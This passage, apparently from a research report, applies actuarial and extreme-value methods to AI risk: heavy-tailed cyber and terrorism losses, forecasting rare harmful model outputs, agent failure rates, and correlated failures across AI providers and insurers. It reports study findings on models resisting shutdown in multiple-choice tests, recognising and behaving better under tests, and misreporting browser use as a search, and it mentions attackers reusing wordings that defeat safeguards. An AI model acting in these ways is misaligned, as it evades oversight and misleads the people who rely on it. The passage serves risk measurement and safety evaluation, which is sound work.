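Ames and colleagues suggested a compromise in which regulators would set the shape of the tail for all banks and each bank would estimate only the scale from its own losses. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need a basis for choosing the shape. Banking regulators could at least look at decades of losses from many banks. Although banks no longer need their old models to set capital, many are adapting them for everyday risk management, according to ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024).

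### Cyber losses

Cyber losses are closer to AI losses, and their tails seem to be very heavy. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, the median loss is $108,000 and the mean is $16.8 million, about 160 times as large. More than nine in ten losses are smaller than the mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used losses between 2008 and 2020 and estimated tail indices below 1 across business sectors and types of risk. Taken literally, these values imply that cyber losses have an infinite mean, which the paper warns could make them uninsurable.

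Those are mostly losses at single companies. Insurers worry more about events that hit many companies together, and there have been few large ones. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to learn about these large events from smaller ones of the same kind. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. They call those that cost less than $1 billion "kittens". Only four events in the period counted as catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

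The claims files did not show each event's total cost, partly because policy limits and deductibles hide the full loss. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year. The sizes were consistent with a power law in which events ten times as large are five to seven times rarer (a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85). An event 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

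The study looks only at events with several victims, so it avoids the common mistake of extrapolating from single failures to joint ones. Its dollar figures are less reliable because they depend on how cost grows with the number of victims, and Henderson and colleagues expect that two events with equally many victims could differ tenfold in cost. The four catastrophes ranked first, second, third and seventh by victims, so cost and number of victims are clearly related, but four events provide little evidence about that relationship at 100 times the size.

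Henderson and colleagues describe a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion as catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with losses in other kinds of insurance. With a tail index below 1, however, the expected annual loss depends heavily on the largest event included in the calculation. By the same curve, an event ten times larger, at $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion, would happen about once in 1,300 years. Its average annual cost would be about one and a half times that of the smaller event. An insurer that holds capital for a 200-year loss may reasonably ignore the larger event, but a government has less reason to because it would have to deal with the consequences.

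### Attacks as large as September 11

Clauset and Woodard used data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were. The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people by the count they used, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the data, a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq. They removed September 11 from the data, fitted several curves to the remaining attacks, and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size during those 40 years.

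| Curve fitted to the tail | Estimated chance | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The power law, with a tail index of about 1.4, gives each deadly attack a probability of 0.000027 of killing at least 2,749 people. Across 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected attacks of this size and a 30% chance of at least one. Statistical tests could not determine which curve was right, but none of them made an attack as large as September 11 very unlikely. Using only data from before 1999 gave a similar answer.

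This is probably the best result the method has had with a man-made disaster. Someone who had fitted these curves in 1998 would have taken an attack of that size seriously, although nothing like it was on record. The method had favourable conditions, because the data covered thousands of attacks over decades, deaths are easy to count, and the attack was only about five times larger than the next largest. But the $100 billion loss in the earlier example is about 1,000 times larger than the largest loss expected in that example's data.

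The estimates also depend on how the analyst groups the attacks. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, made up only 12% of the total, but fitting them separately gave a 48% chance of one as large as September 11, compared with 30% for attacks of all kinds. At least one of these estimates is wrong, even though their intervals overlap, because the chance for all attacks includes the chance for international ones. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results gave 56%. An analyst of AI losses would have to make similar choices, such as whether to fit fraud and software faults together, with far less data.

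For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 if terrorism continued at about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The chance was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000, so the assumed number of attacks mattered more than the choice of curve. No attack that decade was as deadly as September 11. At 2,000 attacks a year, this was the more likely outcome on every curve, so it does not help to choose between them. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, noted that other statisticians questioned in published comments whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, but think the assumptions hold well enough for the whole world over several decades.

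### What a poor estimate is still good for

Even if an insurer cannot trust a 1,000-year return period, it can use the fitted tail index to decide whether to trust its average loss. If the index is above 2, halving the typical error in that average takes four times as many recorded losses. At 1.4, the figure for terrorist attacks, it takes about 11 times as many, and at 1.2 it takes 64 times as many. At 1 or below, no amount of data is enough. An insurer that finds an index close to 1 in its AI claims should therefore not set prices from the average of a few years, however stable that average has been. It can still sell policies with a low limit, because it knows the limit exactly and the limit makes the average payout finite.

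An analyst can also use the fit to see what further evidence someone else's estimate needs, though the recorded losses cannot settle whether that estimate is right. In the $100 billion example, the yearly probability lies between 0.01% and 1%. If an AI company puts it at one in a million, its figure would require a tail index of 1.6, six standard errors above the fitted value. The company would have to explain what stops losses from growing as the record suggests they do, and it might have a good answer, such as a spending cap that no agent can override. Somebody who puts the probability at 5% a year would have to name a kind of failure that has not yet produced a loss.

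## Forecasting rare model behaviour from samples of model outputs

Loss data records a failure only after somebody is harmed, but a developer can look for failures earlier by sampling the model's outputs. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a tester asks one question 10,000 times and three answers are harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.03%. A user who asked the question once would almost certainly get a safe answer, and there would be no incident to log.

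That probability is the query's risk:

p(query) = probability that one randomly sampled answer to the query is bad

A tester can count any kind of output as "bad" if a judge, usually another model, can recognise it. Two queries that have produced only safe answers so far may still have very different risks of producing a bad one, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

Measuring a small risk by counting failures takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that benchmarks on which models score almost perfectly can fail to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%. Over 10 million tasks, a model would fail 10,000 times at the first level and 100 times at the second. As with road deaths, measuring the lower failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which would require almost 10 million runs.

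### Why the worst queries matter most

Suppose a model receives a million queries in a day. Ten of them each have a 1-in-10 risk of a bad answer, and the rest each have a risk of one in a billion. The ten produce one bad answer on average, and the other 999,990 together produce 0.001. A test set of 1,000 random queries has a 1% chance of including any of the ten. If it includes none of them, its average risk is about a thousandth of the true average.

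The chance of at least one bad answer in the day is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is 65% in this example. The chance can also be high when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries had a risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 63%.

### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk of the worst queries from a test set too small to contain them. They measure the risk p of every test query and convert it to a score:

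score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. The conversion keeps the order of the queries but spreads them over a scale with no upper or lower limit.

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme-value theory supports a straight line if the tail is of the Gumbel type, meaning a shape of zero in the generalized Pareto formula. Jones and colleagues expect such a tail by analogy with the way models improve predictably as training grows, but whether these scores have one is an empirical question.

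If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, the share above it is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Converting back gives the forecast risk, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper prints the solution with −b instead of +b, which appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above.

This example uses invented numbers, and its line goes through two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 10,000. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

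| Number of queries, n | Score that one query in n exceeds | Risk of that query | Source |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 10 billion | 0.62 | 58% | Forecast |

With the sign as printed, the formula would give a forecast of 99.6% instead of 1.7% for 100,000 queries and would not reproduce even the measured rows.

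The last row also reflects a strong assumption that the line never levels off, which means the forecast risk always approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. If a safeguard kept the risk from every possible query below 1%, the method would miss that limit unless the test scores had already begun to level off.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They had a model write 100,000 questions on each of 19 chemical and biological topics, then used small samples of questions to forecast the highest risk in larger samples. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

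Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, which treats −log p as log-normal. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The bell curve probably does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries.

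The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of the risks were tiny, though, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one. The method did better at forecasting how common high-risk queries would be, with a typical error of a factor of six, compared with about 4,500 for the log-normal method.

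Most of these tests calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities, without sampling any answers. A harmful answer in different words did not count. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from another model and checked them for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

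They also tested the method on misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions such as whether an AI should accept being shut down. Each "query" was one of 100,000 sets of background instructions that a business might give the model. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when the misaligned answer was never the likelier one in the test sample, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

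Schwarzer and Niekum's independent test was less favourable. They used real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

They trace the errors to three sources. Chance in the choice of test queries usually makes a forecast based on ten scores slightly too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious problem is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set, because its risk may be far from the line. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while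 a deployment of ten billion will include about 100.

### Measuring a small risk with fewer samples

The forecast needs the risk of each test query, and counting bad answers is a slow way to measure it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw answers from a second model that gives bad answers more often, then correct for the difference:

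estimated risk = average of (bad × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the second model)

Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times and a second model once in ten, and that every bad answer is exactly 1,000 times more likely under the second model. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 50 are bad. To estimate the original model's rate, each bad answer counts as 0.001 and every other answer as 0, which gives 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no bad ones.

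In this ideal case, direct sampling would need 500,000 answers, 1,000 times as many, to reach the same precision. The real reduction is smaller because some bad answers are much more over-represented than others. Angell and colleagues could estimate risks near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. If the second model almost never produces one of the original model's typical failures, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may contain no sign of the problem.

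### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues also counted directly. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with openly available weights, then compared one answer per request, produced by choosing the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
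|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so Llama-3.1-8B can score 74.0% without usually complying. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% shows that a standard test with one answer per request provides little evidence about what happens when millions of people use a model, or when one person keeps asking.

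The last column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was wrong less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74.0% could still be false alarms.

Small changes in wording can affect risk more than the choice of model does. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst version, so testing only the original wording would have missed almost all of that risk.

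They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and predicted it well. This was an easy test because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

Newer methods can estimate lower probabilities. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure a failure in a model where it is common, then use the result to estimate its rate in a model where it is rare. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. In one case, 2,000 runs of a model before safety training and 2,000 runs after it typically produced no failures, so direct counting on that scale could not show whether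 the training had helped. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

### From answers to agents

Importance sampling is harder for agents, because a run can include hundreds of actions, each of which affects what happens next. The correction for a whole run is the product of the corrections for every word, so a 10% difference at each word grows to a factor of almost 14,000 over 100 words. Agents often write far more than that.

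*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a version designed to keep these corrections stable. The work was motivated by agents, which can do serious harm by deleting a database just once. The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, and for events rarer than one in 10 million it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But the tests used two small language models and events that a program could check, such as whether certain words appeared, and the method has not yet produced a comparable figure for a working agent.

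In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use tools. They searched the tree of actions an agent might take and the responses it would get, rather than sampling a few runs, and found unsafe runs that ordinary tests had missed. Their safety score is meant to be the probability that the agent stays safe, counting only runs above a minimum likelihood, so an agent could score perfectly and still have a catastrophic path below the cutoff. In the experiments, the score was the fraction of explored runs that the judge considered safe. Because the search was designed to favour unsafe runs, the score is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one will fail.

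Schwarzer and Niekum extended the Gumbel-tail forecast to a simple agent that had to cross a grid without falling into traps. Traps appeared in 0.15% of the layouts, so a test set of 96 layouts contained none about 87% of the time. Training the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14. Training it only to perform better worked just as well, cutting the error by a factor of 15.

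The most realistic evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, replaced its last answer with one from a new model, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how the new model would behave after release. The forecasts differed from its actual behaviour by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

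For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that in 1.7 cases per 100,000 the model would use a web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The actual figure was 35.2. The main cause was a difference between the test set-up and the real product, not a change in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates barely changed. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

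Williams and colleagues also simulated about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. Another model imitated the tools' responses, because running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. A third model did no better than chance at telling real endings from simulated ones. This result is encouraging for common failures, but OpenAI says the conversation method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

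### When the forecasts do not apply

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Ordinary changes in use may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. New tools or new kinds of user could matter far more. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use.

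A determined attacker chooses queries deliberately rather than drawing them at random. Someone who finds a wording that works 19% of the time can repeat it, and has a better than even chance of success within four tries. Attackers also share what works, so a query that is one in a million in the forecast could become common within days. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt.

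If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, every measured risk will be too low, however many answers the tester samples. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations as tests. This does not prove that it behaves differently when tested. It rated simulated conversations almost as natural as real ones, which makes them a better basis for these estimates than conventional tests. The judge could also miss deliberate deception.

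Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They think going further should require extending the same line only a little, but going from 1,000 test queries to 10 billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of 10 million. No one has checked a forecast over that range, and a rare kind of query has many more chances to appear among 10 billion queries.

Even a perfect forecast of bad outputs would leave most of the path to a catastrophe unmeasured:

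expected catastrophes = queries × risk of a bad output × chance that a bad output leads to catastrophe

If a model answered 10 billion queries and an average of one in a million produced a bad output, there would be 10,000 bad outputs. The expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01 if one in a million of those outputs led to a catastrophe, and ten if one in 1,000 did. Sampling the model cannot distinguish between these cases, because they differ only in how often a bad output leads to catastrophe. That depends on the barriers in between, which an analyst would have to assess separately, as in a precursor analysis.

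## Failures that strike many users at once

A shared component can make the worst years far worse without changing the average number of claims, as in the example of the million cars. A claims record can also contain no sign of such a component.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use AI. Each has a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, and the firms fail independently. About ten firms claim in a typical year. Twenty or more claim in about one year in 300, and the chance of 50 or more is below one in a billion billion.

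Now suppose the firms share a component, such as an AI model, that has a 0.5% chance each year of failing and causing a loss at 800 of them. This is a common shock, a single cause that produces failures at many users at the same time. It adds 0.4 percentage points to each firm's yearly risk, so cutting the risk of an ordinary failure to 0.6% keeps the average the same:

expected claims = (1,000 × 0.6%) + (0.5% × 800) = 6 + 4 = 10

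| | Independent failures | With the common shock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Claims in a typical year | 10 | 6 |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | 19 | about 800 |
| Chance that a firm claims, given that another firm has | 1% | 33% |

Ten years of data have a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of containing no shock. The insurer would then see about 60 claims, conclude that each firm has a 0.6% yearly risk, and charge $6,000 per firm when the true average cost is $10,000. A shock would cost about 133 years of those premiums. Ten years without a shock would also be almost no evidence that the shared component is harmless. Someone who initially gave a 50% probability that such a shock was possible would lower it only to 49%.

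Average results can improve while the risk of many failures at once gets worse. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on AI in organisations, argues that this happens when employees defer to the same AI and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 firms used to rely on human staff and each had an independent 2% risk of a claim each year. Switching to the shared component would cut the average from 20 claims a year to 10, but claims in a 1-in-200 year would rise from just over 30 to about 800.

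Covering more firms does not remove the risk of a failure that strikes many users at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary harm averages 0.15 units per AI system and a shock with a 3% probability adds one unit to every system. The expected harm is 0.18 units per system. In a very large group of systems, ordinary harm settles at its average, but the shock occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases. The average harm per system in those cases is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In a simulation with up to 2,048 systems, this average settled at 0.752, and adding more systems would not have lowered it.

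### Why correlation is not enough

In the example with the shock, the correlation between any two firms' claims is about 0.32. The same correlation could arise if the firms often had slightly bad years together or if they very rarely had a disastrous one.

Actuaries describe how losses at different firms are related with a copula, a formula that joins separate loss distributions into one. They convert each firm's loss into a rank between 0 and 1, with its worst years close to 1. The copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks. Two groups of firms can have the same individual loss distributions but different copulas, and only one of the groups may be able to bankrupt its insurer in a single year.

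Tail dependence is the part of this relationship that matters most for catastrophes. It is the chance that one firm has an extremely bad year, given that another firm does, as "extremely bad" comes to mean rarer and rarer years:

tail dependence = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(firm B's rank > q, given that firm A's rank > q)

The best-known copula, the Gaussian, is based on the bell curve and in effect models each firm's year as a mixture of luck shared by all firms and luck of its own. An extreme year usually takes bad luck of both kinds, and a firm's own bad luck does not affect the others. The link between firms therefore weakens farther out in the tail, and tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. The t copula adds a shared multiplier that is occasionally very large and makes the year extreme for all firms. The table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5, with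 four degrees of freedom for the t copula (fewer would mean stronger tail dependence).

| If firm A has a year in its | Chance that B does too, if independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The two copulas look fairly similar in moderately bad years, which provide most of the data, but they differ by a factor of five in the worst 0.1% of years.

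An analyst could fit a Gaussian copula to the 1,000 firms so that any two have the correct chance of claiming together. Under this model, a year with at least 800 claims would occur about once in 1,200 years instead of once in 200. The fit requires a correlation of about 0.76 between the firms' latent risk variables, which the analyst would not guess from a quiet decade. With a correlation of 0.2, the probability of such a year would be below one in 100 billion.

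If no model failure has hit many firms at once, the claims data cover only ordinary failures. After ten years without such a shock, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still 26% a year, and the data cannot show how many firms it would hit. Ordinary claims may be slightly correlated for other reasons, such as a recession or a shared consultant, but that correlation need not resemble the one a failed model would cause.

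*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* names three shocks that AI subscription services might face: a new version that uses more computing for every task, an attack that spreads through connected tools, and a single fault that triggers refunds or compensation under every contract. In place of the missing loss data, it uses cloud outages, failures in the software supply chain, and new model versions that perform worse than the old ones. A cloud outage can show how many firms stop working when a provider does, and a bad software update can show how far a fault spreads before someone withdraws the update. Neither reveals much about a model that stays online and gives wrong answers.

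### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-measured recent case of a software failure hitting many users at once did not involve AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Airlines, hospitals and banks stopped work on the same day, although they had little in common except the software.

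Parametrix, a cloud risk company, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated worldwide insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. These are early model estimates, not totals of paid claims, but both indicate that insurers bore only a small part of the cost. An analyst using claims alone would therefore have missed most of the losses.

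CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That stopped it spreading, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. An AI provider can switch back to an earlier model just as quickly, but this would not recover files that agents had already deleted or reverse payments they had made.

The November 2025 outage mentioned at the start of the report, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, was probably at least as costly. Two shared failures of this size within 16 months suggest that they are much more common than 1-in-200-year events, though a period chosen because it contains both can't give a reliable rate. ChatGPT had an outage in June 2025, when a routine update disconnected many of the processors that OpenAI's models run on. It worked badly or not at all for many users for much of a day. Most of them could wait or do the work themselves,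 but a firm that has since handed the work to AI agents may no longer have staff who can do it.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Firms that use different AI providers can still fail together. Cueto describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that firms depend on the same provider or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or assumptions. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

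Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

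Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both answer it correctly will count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few other errors. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so both people and models are more likely to choose them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference is justified, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But when models tend to make the same mistakes, applying to many firms gives a wrongly rejected applicant less protection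 than it would if the mistakes were independent.

Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors are probably the main reason it was so low. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

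AI models also share errors when they write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Voting among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that human programmers also share errors, even when they work separately. Replacing people with AI therefore raises the risk of joint failures only if models' errors overlap more than those of the people they replace, and few of these studies measure that.

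Forecasting gives the highest correlations, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as reasons. But even perfect forecasters with the same information would have correlated errors, because an unlikely event surprises all of them. If two weather forecasters both correctly put the chance of rain at 10% and it rains, both are off by 90 percentage points.

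These results are good evidence that buying from several AI companies provides less protection than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about counting providers. But the results do not show that losses will arrive together. Two models that would give the same wrong answer cause a joint loss only if many people ask the question at around the same time, or if the errors stay hidden and then surface together. Errors could surface together if a court ruled against one firm's hiring model and rejected applicants then sued hundreds of other firms. The year of the ruling would look like a common shock in the claims record, although the errors had built up over several years.

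### How concentrated the providers are

According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models that firms build products on. If the three had shares of 40%, 25% and 15%, a failure at the largest alone would affect at most 40% of deployments. All three would have to fail together to affect 80%, perhaps because they share a cloud service or a widely used piece of software, or because one attack works on all of them.

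Bengio and colleagues point out that the same few models serve healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can affect sectors that insurers have traditionally treated as separate. A European Systemic Risk Board report (ESRB 2025) ranks the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk in the financial system, with the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the small number of providers second and the similarity of models third.

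Insurers could also share a faulty model themselves. If several used the same foundation model to estimate future claims, one error in it could leave them all short of money in the same year, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns. Buying estimates from different vendors would not help if the vendors had all built on that model.

### Whether insurers can cover joint failures

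In November 2026 the broker Aon warned that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to systemic risks from failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla similarly describe an "inherent correlation across seemingly diverse portfolios", according to Asia Insurance Review. Brokers earn money by arranging protection against such losses, but their reasoning matches the calculation for the 1,000 firms.

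Leung and colleagues test the failure of a foundation model against their six criteria for an insurable risk. Such a failure meets the criteria on chance and intent, because it is random from the customer's point of view and customers cannot cause it. Its probability is partly assessable, because providers publish their outages. It does not meet the criteria on independence, a bounded maximum loss and affordability. They regard independence and affordability as the binding constraints, since a premium that covered the largest joint loss would be more than any customer would pay.

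The example shows why. Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, and its investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk. (The 8% is invented.)

| | Independent failures | With the common shock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected losses per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $9 million | $790 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per firm | $720 | $63,200 |

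With the shock, a firm would pay about $73,000 a year for cover that returns $10,000 on average. Few would buy it.

But this assumes that one insurer holds the whole risk and no others. For a global reinsurer that also covers earthquakes and hurricanes, an $800 million AI loss is unlikely to coincide with those disasters, so the extra capital would cost much less. Whether insurers can afford a shock therefore depends on its size relative to all the capital that could share it. The industry could easily cover the insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage, but a loss of $100 billion would be far harder to absorb.

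Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for sharing such losses and expect them to appear roughly in order of difficulty. Providers' promises to compensate customers and firms' use of backup models already exist. Member-owned mutual insurers could follow, then reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses to investors) and finally government support. Investors have not yet bought catastrophe bonds for AI because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger for payment. An outage lasting a set number of hours would be easy to verify but might bear little relation to customers' losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and shares liability for nuclear accidents.

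Insurers could make a large shock worse by withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. After an AI catastrophe, a firm that had suffered no AI failure could similarly lose its cover and have to stop using AI.

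### Reasons joint losses may stay small

Firms use the same model for different tasks, so an error in one task may harm only some of them. A model that misreads a tax rule harms accountants but not warehouses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, 400 of them use the same provider, 10% of those use its model for tax, and the error costs a fifth of that group $1 million each. The insurer receives eight claims, too few to notice in an ordinary year. An outage or a stolen set of access keys could affect all 400 firms, so the size of the shock depends on the kind of failure as well as the provider's market share.

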